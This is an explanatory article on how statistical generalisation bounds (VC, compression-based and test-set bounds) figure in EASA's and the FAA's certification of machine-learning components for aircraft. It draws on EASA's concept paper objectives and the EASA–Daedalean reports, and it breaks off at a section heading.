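# Statistical evidence of generalization in the certification of machine learning for aircraft and road vehicles

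## What certification asks for and why learned components are difficult

Certification is the process by which a public authority confirms that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, supplies the evidence. For decades, the evidence about software concerned code that people wrote to meet written requirements. With machine learning, engineers instead choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, such as a neural network, and a training algorithm sets those numbers from examples. Manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

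The applicant can show how well the trained network works on the images already collected, but the authority needs to know how well it will work on new ones. Researchers call this ability to work on new images generalisation. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies it, offers ways to bound how far performance can drop from the collected images to new ones. Authorities and standards bodies have to decide whether to ask for such bounds, rely on testing, or combine the two. Makers of road vehicles face the same choice under their own standards.

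### Severity and permitted probability

Aviation safety analysis starts from consequences: the worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be. The usual figures for large aeroplanes appear in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on aircraft systems. Failures with no effect on safety carry no limit. The other classes are these:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
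|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

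Analysts calculate the average by dividing the number of failures they predict over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly that long, so analysts calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts instead of observing it. For example, if two independent channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

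The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. An acceptable calculated probability is also not normally sufficient on its own, because the inputs to the calculation are uncertain. The FAA treats these figures as support for engineering judgement, not as a replacement for it.

### Software without a failure rate

Mechanical and electronic parts break at measurable rates, but software does not wear out. A mistake in the code is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so there is no obvious rate to enter into the calculation, and in practice nobody enters one. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a research project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, describes the treatment of software in safety assessments as purely qualitative. This treatment assumes, though engineers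 seldom say so, that design errors will not contribute to the hazard if a team has developed the software with enough rigour.

Exhaustive testing can still work for simple systems. For complex ones, the FAA explains, engineers may be unable to determine all the states the system can be in, or the number of tests may be impractically large. They instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to show that the developers found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

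How much of this an applicant must do depends on the assurance level, which runs from A, where failure may be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no safety effect. Engineers assign a level to each aircraft function, then to each item of software or hardware that implements it. The general term for the level is DAL, and an item's level is called its IDAL. Higher levels have more objectives. The Australian defence aviation authority, DASA, lists planning, requirements, development and verification among the phases these objectives can cover.

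The details for software are in a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning whenever the aeroplane descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Developers break this into more detailed requirements, write code for each, and record which lines serve which requirement. Reviewers check each step. Testers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code they exercised, known as structural coverage. If a branch of the program never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there. Redman and colleagues stress that requirements-based tests and a visible internal structure work together. The combination lets an applicant claim that the software does what its designers intended and nothing else.

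### Where the method fails for a neural network

Engineers can write detailed requirements for a landing-gear warning, but not for recognising a runway. Redman and colleagues described the same problem in specifying how a road vehicle should recognise a pedestrian. In a learned component, labelled examples take the place of the missing requirements. Redman and colleagues considered them an inadequate substitute, because the examples may leave out situations and may not be typical of what the component will meet.

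Learned components also break the links between requirement and implementation. An engineer can print out every weight in a network (the numbers set by training), but no weight can be traced to the requirement about fog or the one about short runways, because each contributes a little to every output. This also makes coverage a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, so a tester can run all of them with one photograph and learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next.

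Human review is also less effective, because changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer. A reviewer who finds the data reasonable may therefore miss details that change the network's output. Redundancy, the standard remedy for unreliable hardware, may need rethinking too. Running identical copies of a network on two computers protects against the failure of one computer, but both copies make the same mistake when given the same image.

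Engineers can prove particular properties of some small networks. Redman and colleagues describe Reluplex, an algorithm that checks whether a network's output can ever violate a stated condition. Its developers demonstrated it on collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. In 2020, Redman and colleagues judged it computationally infeasible for networks that process images, although one successor was already up to 200 times faster and another had improved on that by a factor of 20. A proof also needs a condition that someone can write down, and "the network finds the runway whenever there is one in the picture" depends on the missing specification of what a runway looks like in an image.

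The early guidance concentrates on models that developers freeze before approval. A frozen model is a fixed function which, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, responds consistently to similar inputs. Software certification involves statistics because it is uncertain which inputs the model will receive and how many of them it will get wrong.

### The generalisation gap

In its concept paper on machine learning applications, EASA extends development assurance with "learning assurance". These planned activities are meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven training process, and that the result performs, generalises and withstands difficult conditions well enough. They apply to the ML constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need, treated as a unit.

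Every such constituent has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated ranges and combinations of conditions in which it is designed to work. For a runway detector, the ODD might include distance to the runway, time of day, visibility, image brightness and blur from camera vibration. EASA asks for distributions as well as ranges, so that the description covers how often each condition occurs. It also asks for the dependencies between conditions, since the permitted range of one may depend on the value of another.

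Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights and the validation set to choose among design options, such as the number of layers. They use the test set to assess the finished model, and must keep it separate from the other two because a model can do well on examples used to develop it just by fitting their peculiarities.

Error on data from development is in-sample error. Error on the data that arrives in service is out-of-sample error, which nobody can measure in advance. (The usage wobbles a little: EASA counts all three sets as in-sample data in its glossary, but uses the training error alone in its formula.) The generalisation gap is the distance between the two:

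gap = | out-of-sample error − in-sample error |

A generalisation bound is a statement about the size of this gap, and it takes the form

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ (delta) is an upper limit on the chance of drawing data for which the real gap is at least that large. For example, a runway detector might be wrong on 2% of the development images, and the applicant might have a bound with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. If a thousand teams each collected a data set of the same size from the same source and trained their own model, on average fewer than one would end up with a gap of one percentage point or more. The applicant can therefore claim, with 99.9% confidence, that the expected error in operation is below 3%.

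The probability δ concerns the drawing of the data set, not the chance of failure on a particular flight. The tolerance ε is in errors per image, and converting it to failures per flight hour takes a separate calculation with its own assumptions. The 3% is an average over the whole domain, so a model could satisfy the bound while failing on every image with a low sun ahead, provided such images are rare. A small gap also does not imply a small error, since a detector that is wrong 40% of the time in both development and service has no gap.

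The usual bounds also assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each sample is drawn separately from the same distribution, here the one the aircraft will meet in operation. Suppose an applicant films ten approaches to one airport on clear July afternoons and cuts each film into 1,000 frames, giving 10,000 images. Neighbouring frames are almost copies of one another, so the effective number of independent observations is much closer to ten than to 10,000. If the aircraft will also land in January, the images come from the wrong distribution, and more July films will not fix that. EASA builds the i.i.d. assumption into its definition of generalisation, which covers unseen data from the same distribution as the training set.

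A data set is complete if it covers all of the ODD, and representative if its samples follow the distribution expected in operation. A data set can be complete without being representative. If an applicant collects 500 images for every combination of weather and light, the set covers the domain, but fog makes up far more of the data than it does of real flying, so the unweighted average error over the set does not estimate the error in service.

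### The W-shaped process

Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to design and code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA adapts this into a W, keeping the traditional system-level steps at the top and adding steps for learning beneath them. The applicant captures the requirements for the ML constituent and defines its ODD, then collects, labels and checks the data. Developers then choose the model family, learning algorithm and performance measures, train the model, and verify it on the test set. In the second half of the W, engineers convert the trained model into a version that can run on the aircraft's computer, verify that version and integrate it with the rest of the system. In practice, teams often return to earlier steps. If poor test results lead developers to change the data or the training settings, they have used information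 from the test set, and EASA warns that they may then need a new, independent one.

### Which documents bind an applicant

The documents in this field differ greatly in authority, and similar wording can hide the difference. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is a final rule that amended the airworthiness regulations for large aeroplanes, which are law. Those regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The figure of 10⁻⁹ usually attached to this phrase comes from the advisory circular, which the FAA says does not have the force of law.

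That circular describes a means of compliance, a method that an authority accepts for showing that an applicant meets a requirement. A requirement may have more than one. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), applicants may use the software standard described above or propose another means, provided that it ensures equivalent software safety and EASA approves it. The American counterpart, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), is also optional, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

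DO-178C is a consensus standard, a text that specialists agree on in the committees of a standards body. RTCA and its European partner EUROCAE published it. Such a standard is not binding by itself, but gains standing in certification when authorities recognise it, as both agencies did with DO-178C. A research report, such as *AFE 87*, has no authority beyond its evidence and arguments. The same is true of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Although it comes from a standards body, it is an information report that reviews whether the existing standards suit machine learning and outlines what a new one would need.

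EASA states that its concept paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. But the agency can apply the paper's contents to an individual project through a certification review item, a document that records how a particular applicant will deal with a particular issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done so with several manufacturers. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA also states that it will at first accept no ML constituent that includes items at assurance level A or B. EASA's request for generalisation bounds is in this paper, so it is provisional too.

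## EASA's request for generalisation bounds

EASA published the latest final version of its concept paper, Issue 02, in March 2024. The paper breaks learning assurance into numbered objectives and follows most of them with an "anticipated" means of compliance, a method that EASA expects to accept but may still revise. The objectives on the learning process carry the prefix LM, and three of them deal directly with generalisation:

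| Objective | Stage | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Before training | Provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" |
| LM-09 | After training | Measure the model's performance on the test set and document the result |
| LM-14 | After training | Verify the anticipated bounds using the test set |

For the runway detector with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, LM-04 requires the company developing it to state this bound before training. The trained detector gets 2% of the training images wrong. Under LM-09, the company runs the detector on the test set and passes the result to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Under LM-14, it checks the result against the bound. A test error of 2.4% would be within the bound. A test error of 6% would suggest that an assumption behind the bound was false, such as the assumption that the training and test images came from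 the same distribution.

Under LM-09, EASA also wants the applicant to explain any divergence from the metrics used for LM-04. "Divergence" could mean that the same metric gave different values, or that the applicant used different metrics at the two stages. Different metrics are quite likely, because the classical bounds concern yes-or-no mistakes, while a safety assessment may require knowing by how many metres the detector misplaces the runway.

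None of the three objectives sets a value for the tolerance ε or the probability δ. An applicant could meet the literal wording of LM-04 with a quantifiable bound of 40 percentage points, which would be too loose to be useful. EASA leaves the applicant to define and document acceptable levels for the metrics, because those levels depend on the use.

### The VC bound

For the means of compliance with LM-04, EASA turns to statistical learning theory, and in particular to a 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They related a learning algorithm's ability to generalise to the richness of the family of models from which it chooses. EASA gives this example of a complexity-based bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

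G(f̂, D_train) < √( [ d_VC · log(2|D_train| / d_VC) + log(1/δ) ] / |D_train| )

- G(f̂, D_train) is the generalisation gap of the trained model f̂, measured from its error on the training set D_train.
- |D_train| is the number of examples in that set.
- d_VC is the VC dimension of the model family, a measure of its richness.
- δ is the permitted chance of drawing a training set for which the bound fails.
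- log is the natural logarithm.

The right-hand side is the ε of the general formula. More data make it smaller, and a richer model family makes it larger.

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. In the family of straight lines on a sheet of paper, each line labels the points on one side "yes" and those on the other side "no". Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and for each one there is a line that produces it. No set of four points has this property. For instance, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The VC dimension of this family is therefore three.

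The VC dimension matters because a family that can reproduce any labels on a data set will fit that set whether or not there is anything to learn, so a good fit is no evidence of good performance on new data. A good fit becomes evidence once the data set is much larger than the VC dimension.

With straight lines, 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a gap of less than 5.8 percentage points. A million examples bring this down to 0.7. Extra confidence is much cheaper than extra precision: with 10,000 examples, cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion only widens the bound from 5.8 to 6.9 points. (Textbook versions of the bound usually have larger constants than EASA's compact formula, so a real calculation would come out somewhat worse.)

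The bound covers every model in the family at once, so it is valid however the training algorithm arrived at the final model. But it also has to allow for the worst model the algorithm could have picked, and for neural networks this requires a very large amount of training data. Networks that process images often have millions of weights, and their VC dimensions tend to be at least as large. With a VC dimension of one million, the formula requires about 124 billion training examples to keep the gap within one percentage point.

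In the same passage, EASA concedes that the bounds are often too large for large models such as neural networks, unless the applicant has "an unreasonable amount of training data". It takes this judgement from its 2020 report with the company Daedalean, which evaluated such bounds numerically. But EASA suggests compressing a model to reduce its complexity, which can strengthen the bound, and does not rule out that applicants could rely on sharper bounds "in a foreseeable future".

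### What remains of LM-04 when the bound comes from a test

In the meantime, EASA says, applicants can obtain during the testing phase bounds that do not depend on model complexity, and it refers to 2018 work by Kenji Kawaguchi. EASA gives as a drawback the need for a large test set in addition to the training set.

A standard test-set bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent samples. If an applicant tests a fixed model on n independent samples from the distribution met in operation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

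| E_out − E_test | < √( log(2/δ) / 2n )

where E_out is the expected error in operation and E_test is the error on the test set. The formula contains no VC dimension, because the applicant fixed the model before looking at the test data. There is only one model to worry about, and its size is irrelevant. With δ = 0.001, about 38,000 independent test images are enough to hold the difference to one percentage point, whether the network has a hundred weights or a hundred million.

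EASA measures the generalisation gap from the training error, while the test-set bound starts from the test error. An applicant can convert the test-set bound into a bound on EASA's gap by adding the test error minus the training error. If the training error is 1%, the test error 2% and the test-set bound one percentage point, the error in operation is below 3% and EASA's gap is below two points. The figure needed for the safety assessment is the 3%, which is calculated without the training error, so an applicant who relies on the test set does not need the generalisation gap as EASA defines it.

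One thing LM-04 adds to a well-designed test is planning. The width of the test-set bound depends only on n and δ, so an applicant can calculate it before training. LM-04 then amounts to a commitment to collect a set number of independent test samples and report the result at a stated confidence. This improves on reporting "98% correct on the test set", which could be based on fifty images or fifty thousand. The commitment also prevents an applicant from choosing a confidence level after the test to make the result look good.

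LM-14 makes sense for a bound computed from training data, because the test set provides a separate check. It is harder to interpret when the bound itself comes from the test set, because the same data cannot independently confirm it. The applicant could draw a second test set, or treat LM-14 as a check that the samples were independent and came from the right distribution. The anticipated means of compliance does not specify which. EASA asks there only for a record of evidence that the bounds are valid, and expects a research project called MLEAP to refine the method.

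Giving up the complexity-based bound also makes it harder for applicants to choose between models and retrain them. A useful bound of that kind would cover every model in the family, so a team could train ten versions on the same data and choose the best without weakening the guarantee. A test-set bound covers only one fixed model, so a retrained version needs its own evaluation and sometimes new test data.

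For large networks, an applicant can currently meet LM-04 with a planned test and a confidence limit. The mathematics is ordinary sampling, much as it would be for testing a batch of light bulbs. EASA's paper gives, as an example, bounds from learning theory that relate the generalisation gap to the richness of the model family, but applicants can seldom use them.

### Other objectives that bear on generalisation

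The paper also draws on learning theory to advise applicants on choosing a model. Under the objective LM-07-SL, the applicant should manage the bias–variance trade-off by choosing a model family rich enough to capture the task but not so rich that the result depends heavily on which examples are in the training set. EASA notes that simpler models may generalise better, and allows an applicant to prefer a simpler model with a somewhat larger error if it still meets the performance requirements. It suggests estimating bias and variance by methods such as k-fold sampling, in which developers divide the data into k parts and train k times, leaving out a different part each time. This advice follows the same reasoning as the VC bound but does not guarantee any particular generalisation gap.

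Both kinds of bound limit an average, so a model can meet them and still perform badly in rare conditions. EASA covers these conditions through separate objectives. Under LM-12 the applicant must test, across the whole ODD including its edges, whether small disturbances such as sensor noise change the model's output. Under LM-13 the applicant tests adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial cases, which testers devise to make the model fail. Because testers choose all these cases deliberately, the cases are not a random sample of operation, and the formulas above do not apply to them. Adding a thousand difficult fog images to the test set may well reveal a weakness, but it biases the estimate of the average error unless the applicant analyses them separately.

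EASA also treats complete and representative data sets as a prerequisite for deriving generalisation bounds, and requires that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. That rule would not by itself ensure statistical independence, since neighbouring frames of a video are different data points but strongly correlated.

A bound on the trained model applies to the version converted for the aircraft's computer only if the two behave alike. A further set of objectives requires the applicant to show that the conversion did not harm the model's properties, run the converted version on the test set and explain any difference in the results.

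### Checking every input

For some functions, an applicant can avoid statistics. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns (HCAS) and one that advises climbs and descents (VCAS). In both, a very large table already lists the correct advice for each combination of distance, angle, speed and other inputs. The researchers want a neural network only because it needs less memory. The table for a realistic system needs at least 4 GiB, while current flight computers have a few hundred megabytes.

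The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables and then tested them on every entry. The networks gave the correct advice for 99.65% of the entries for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. The researchers stored the remaining entries and their correct advice in a smaller table called a safety net. In flight, the system would check the safety net first and use the network only if the current situation wasn't there. Together, the network and safety net therefore give the correct advice for every entry, and they take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS.

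Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies LM-04 with a gap of exactly zero, which is a stronger guarantee than any probabilistic bound. Their argument holds for the entries in the table. Real distances and speeds fall between those entries, and the system rounds them to the nearest one, so the guarantee does not show that the resulting advice is right for the actual situation. The tables are also small. One part of HCAS has 53,792 entries, while they estimate about 1.2 billion for the corresponding part of a full system.

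The larger obstacle to using the method elsewhere is that it needs a complete list of inputs with the right answer to each. No such list exists for a runway detector. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and nobody has labelled which of them show a runway. Engineers can use the deterministic method only where they already have a full specification, so the case for statistical bounds applies to systems that lack one.

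### Limits on criticality and on learning in service

EASA limits the damage a wrong bound could do by restricting what learned components may be used for. As noted above, it initially excludes items at assurance levels A and B, which leaves level C and below. Level C normally applies to items whose failure would have major effects, and level B to those whose failure would have hazardous effects, although an item's level also depends on the design of the surrounding system. Research has not gone much further than this limit. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that conventional development assurance can accommodate machine learning up to level C in selected applications, including runway sign recognition, but they consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

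The limit is stricter for unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data, for example by grouping flights with similar trajectories. EASA limits its use to level D, or the corresponding levels for air traffic management, partly because applicants may find LM-04 and LM-14 harder to satisfy. Without labels there is often no agreed right answer, and so no obvious error to bound. EASA partly addresses this by having the applicant label the test set. The applicant may also label the other data sets, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use it as evidence for some of the objectives.

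This is the only place where EASA ties the permitted criticality to how hard it is to bound generalisation. For supervised learning, a tighter bound does not give an applicant access to levels A and B.

EASA also states that it will not accept applications at this stage for systems that learn in service, which it calls online learning. The applicant must confirm that the system has no such capability. The statistics support this exclusion, because a test-set bound applies only to the model that was tested, and a system that adjusts its weights after every flight is no longer that model. A complexity-based bound could in principle still hold after the weights change, since it covers the whole family of models, but it would need new data from a stable distribution and would still be too loose.

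### From Issue 01 to Issue 03

EASA published Issue 01 in December 2021 for Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a human. It expected to draw on certification projects and the work of standards committees to complete the means of compliance. One challenge it listed was "elaborating pertinent guarantees" on robustness and the absence of unintended functions.

In the draft of Issue 02, EASA added Level 2, in which humans and AI work as a team, but kept to supervised learning and left unsupervised learning for a later release. It also named the research project MLEAP as a source for the means of compliance. The final text included unsupervised learning after all, along with the warnings about LM-04 and LM-14 and the limit to level D. By then the chapter on learning assurance had grown from about 22 pages in Issue 01 to 38. The item about "pertinent guarantees" had become one about "ensuring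 robustness", though this small change proves little by itself. EASA ends its guidance on both LM-04 and LM-14 by saying that it expects refinements from MLEAP, so it made the request before it had a settled method for meeting it.

The next version, Proposed Issue 03, is still a draft. EASA (2026) released it in June for a ten-week comment period that closed on 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge; and to Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent.

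According to Christensen and colleagues, the draft also splits LM-04 into two objectives. S-LM-06 covers bounds that the applicant derives *a priori*, before seeing the test results. SU-LM-14 covers what the applicant can establish *a posteriori* and includes the content of the old LM-14. If S and U stand for supervised and unsupervised learning, as seems likely, EASA would no longer expect an *a priori* bound for unsupervised learning.

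Splitting the request into two objectives makes it clearer. Under Issue 02, an applicant could answer a request for an anticipated bound with one obtained in testing, and was then supposed to verify that bound by testing. Now evidence from the test set falls under a separate objective, and the *a priori* objective must be met without it. Christensen and colleagues consider the theoretical bounds still too loose to meet that objective for large networks. They have an interest in this conclusion, since their own method is an alternative to such bounds, but EASA reached much the same view in Issue 02.

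### The AI Act and rulemaking task RMT.0742

A concept paper cannot bind applicants in general, so EASA has begun to turn this one into regulatory material. The immediate reason is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements take effect in aviation mainly through the sector's own rules, because Article 108 amends the basic regulation on civil aviation so that future rules on AI safety components must take them into account.

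The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and sufficiently representative data, but not a generalisation bound. EASA could therefore drop LM-04 and still give effect to the Act, so including LM-04 in aviation rules would be EASA's choice.

The work takes place under rulemaking task RMT.0742. In EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, Issue 02 is the stated basis, which puts LM-04 and LM-14 among the source material. The task has four parts:

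- a regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation that responds to the Act
- general means of compliance and guidance to go with it
- changes to the rules of the aviation domains named in Article 108
- changes to the rules of other domains, such as aerodromes

The list of rules that EASA intends to amend has 17 entries, from the initial airworthiness of aircraft to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

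The first product was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA had planned to start with such "soft law" and leave binding regulations for later. EASA presents the proposal as a general framework that should maintain the current level of safety and could later extend to further domains. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

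EASA is starting from Issue 02 but does not have to carry over every objective unchanged. If a specification includes a bound, every applicant has to provide one, but if the bound appears only in a means of compliance, an applicant may propose another way to show that the model generalises. Proposed Issue 03 came out seven months after the NPA and, as Christensen and colleagues read it, still contains both an *a priori* and an *a posteriori* objective, so EASA had not abandoned generalisation bounds by the middle of 2026.

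AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation on the NPA would last three months. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists transparency, human oversight and safety assurance over a system's whole life among the challenges that the proposal addresses. Generalisation bounds would contribute little to transparency, because they limit how often a model is wrong on average but don't help a pilot judge whether it is wrong now.

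EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules of individual aviation domains. In a status paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work, but no second proposal. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other questions, how they have verified that a model performs well enough and meets "generalisation and robustness properties". It does not mention bounds, ε or δ, although a short list of questions for a general audience is a poor guide to the wording of future rules. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) shows this phase of rulemaking continuing until 2027.

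## The EASA–Daedalean reports on neural networks

EASA worked out much of its approach to generalisation in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that develops autonomous flight control software. Each project produced a report titled "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN), the first in March 2020 and the second in 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current public version of the second report, summarises the argument of the first and extends it to the computers that run a network in flight.

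The reports are not binding. Cima and colleagues, who include staff of both organisations, state that nothing in their report should create expectations about a future certification. Daedalean also had an interest in a favourable answer, because it develops the landing and traffic-detection systems used as examples. The reports nevertheless directly influenced EASA's guidance. EASA called the first report a "first major step" in defining learning assurance. When it announced the second, EASA (2021) said it had already used findings from both projects in its first draft guidance on machine learning. The W-shaped process comes from the first report, and EASA's later concept paper gives the same VC formula as Cima and colleagues.

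### From measured error to guaranteed error

Adding a bound on the generalisation gap to a network's measured error gives a guaranteed level of performance that safety engineers can use in their analysis. Cima and colleagues treat this guarantee as the basis for using machine learning in safety-critical systems, provided that future images come from the right distribution.

The bound can come from the complexity of the model family, from compressing the model, or from testing:

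| Kind of bound | What the applicant measures | Main assumptions | What EASA and Daedalean concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity-based | Error on the training set | i.i.d. training data; a model family chosen in advance | Valid, but usually too loose for large networks |
| Compression-based | Training error of a simplified model | The same, plus a method of compression chosen in advance | Can be tighter, but requires changes to the model |
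| Test-set | Error on held-out data | i.i.d. test data that played no part in development | Usable now, at the cost of a large separate test set |

Cima and colleagues claim that an applicant who handles the data and the learning process properly has mathematically proved the system correct. This is an overstatement, because the theorems bound only an average error and assume i.i.d. samples. No theorem can show that an applicant's images meet that assumption.

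### The VC bound for a large network

The VC bound covers every model in the family, so Cima and colleagues conclude that the details of training are in theory irrelevant. This suits regulators, who would not have to assess a training process that nobody can fully explain.

The formula gives a weak guarantee for a network with a VC dimension of 10⁶ and 10⁶ training examples. The logarithm is then log 2, or about 0.693, and the term for δ is negligible, so the bound on the gap is √0.693, or about 0.83. If the network is wrong on 1% of the training images, the applicant can guarantee only that it will be wrong on at most about 84% of new ones, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong about 50% of the time.

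The usual textbook version of the bound adds 1 to the logarithm, which raises the result from 0.83 to 1.30. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it carries no information. EASA's compact formula also does not apply when the VC dimension is too large for the number of examples, and using it there can make a richer family appear to have a much better guarantee. With a VC dimension of two million and one million examples, for instance, the logarithm is log 1, or zero, and at 95% confidence the formula gives a gap below 0.2 percentage points. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the condition that a neural network's VC dimension must be smaller than the number of samples.

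Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires 124 billion examples, or about 124,000 per unit of VC dimension. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second could have around 100 million parameters. Even if its VC dimension were no larger than its number of parameters, it would need about 12 trillion training examples for the same bound.

This shows that the bound uses too little information about the network, not that the network is bad. According to a lecture at the University of Washington, a network that has fitted random labels has the same VC dimension as one that has fitted true labels. Suppose a developer labels a million images by tossing a coin, and the network is large enough to memorise the results. It makes no errors in training but is wrong on half of all new images, a gap of 50 percentage points. The VC bound is the same for this network as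 for one trained on the real labels, so it must be at least 50 points for both. Better constants in the formula would not help, because a useful bound has to take account of the data or of the weights that training produced.

### Compressing the network

Compression-based bounds do this by asking how briefly someone could describe the trained network. If a developer can store it in b bits, using a format chosen before seeing the data, it is one of at most 2ᵇ possible networks, however many weights it started with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives a bound for such a finite family by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model and adding up the chances of failure. With its constants written out, the bound is

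gap < √( [ b · log 2 + log(2/δ) ] / 2|D| )

where |D| is again the number of training examples. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.3, which is vacuous. If the developer can compress the network to 100,000 bits, the bound falls to 0.19. That is meaningful, but still far from one percentage point. To reach 0.01 with the same data, the developer would have to describe the network in 283 bits, about as much as 35 characters of text. With 100,000 bits, it would take about 350 million examples.

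The first report drew on a more refined version of this idea from *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018). The paper answers the objection about random labels by relying on measurable properties that strengthen during training as a network generalises better and that are absent from networks trained on random data.

However, the guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (2021) describes one way to extend it. Developers train a simpler network to give nearly the same outputs as the original, and the simpler network's bound then applies to the original too, provided the method of generating extra training data behaves well. It may be more practical to fly the compressed network. Cima and colleagues point out that developers often simplify a network for the aircraft's computer anyway, and that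 the simpler version may need less data for the same guarantee.

PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, start from a probability distribution over all possible networks, chosen before training. The bound grows with the distance between this distribution and another centred on the trained network. Many of these bounds apply to a network whose weights receive random noise each time it runs. This makes them awkward for certification, because an applicant wants approval for one fixed function.

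### Testing the finished network

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller figure from much less data. With 10⁵ independent test samples and 95% confidence, the error in operation lies within √(log 40 / 200,000), or about 0.004, of the test error. The two bounds compare as follows:

| Independent samples | VC bound from training data (VC dimension 10⁶) | Hoeffding bound from test data |
|---|---|---|
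| 10⁵ | Does not apply | 0.0043 |
| 10⁶ | 0.83 | 0.0014 |
| 10⁸ | 0.23 | 0.00014 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.031 | 0.000014 |
| 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.010 | 0.000004 |

Still, neither 0.004 nor 0.83 measures the network's quality, because an engineer can calculate both before training it. If the network then gets 30% of the test images wrong, Hoeffding's bound puts its true error rate within half a percentage point of 30%, which is poor.

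A team can test several models on the same data if it accounts for the greater chance that one will do well by luck. With 10⁵ samples, the bound widens only from 0.0043 for one network to 0.0064 for 100, provided all the networks are finished before the test. This calculation is no longer valid if developers use one test result to improve the next network, and Cima and colleagues warn that applicants must control repeated evaluations carefully or lose the guarantee.

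Theorists have accepted the advantage of testing fairly readily. The 2018 work on compression concedes that "held-out data easily establishes generalization in practice". It mainly aims to find out which properties make networks generalise, in the hope of designing and training better ones. A regulator needs a reliable number, and a test may be enough to provide it.

### Tighter bounds in 2025 and 2026

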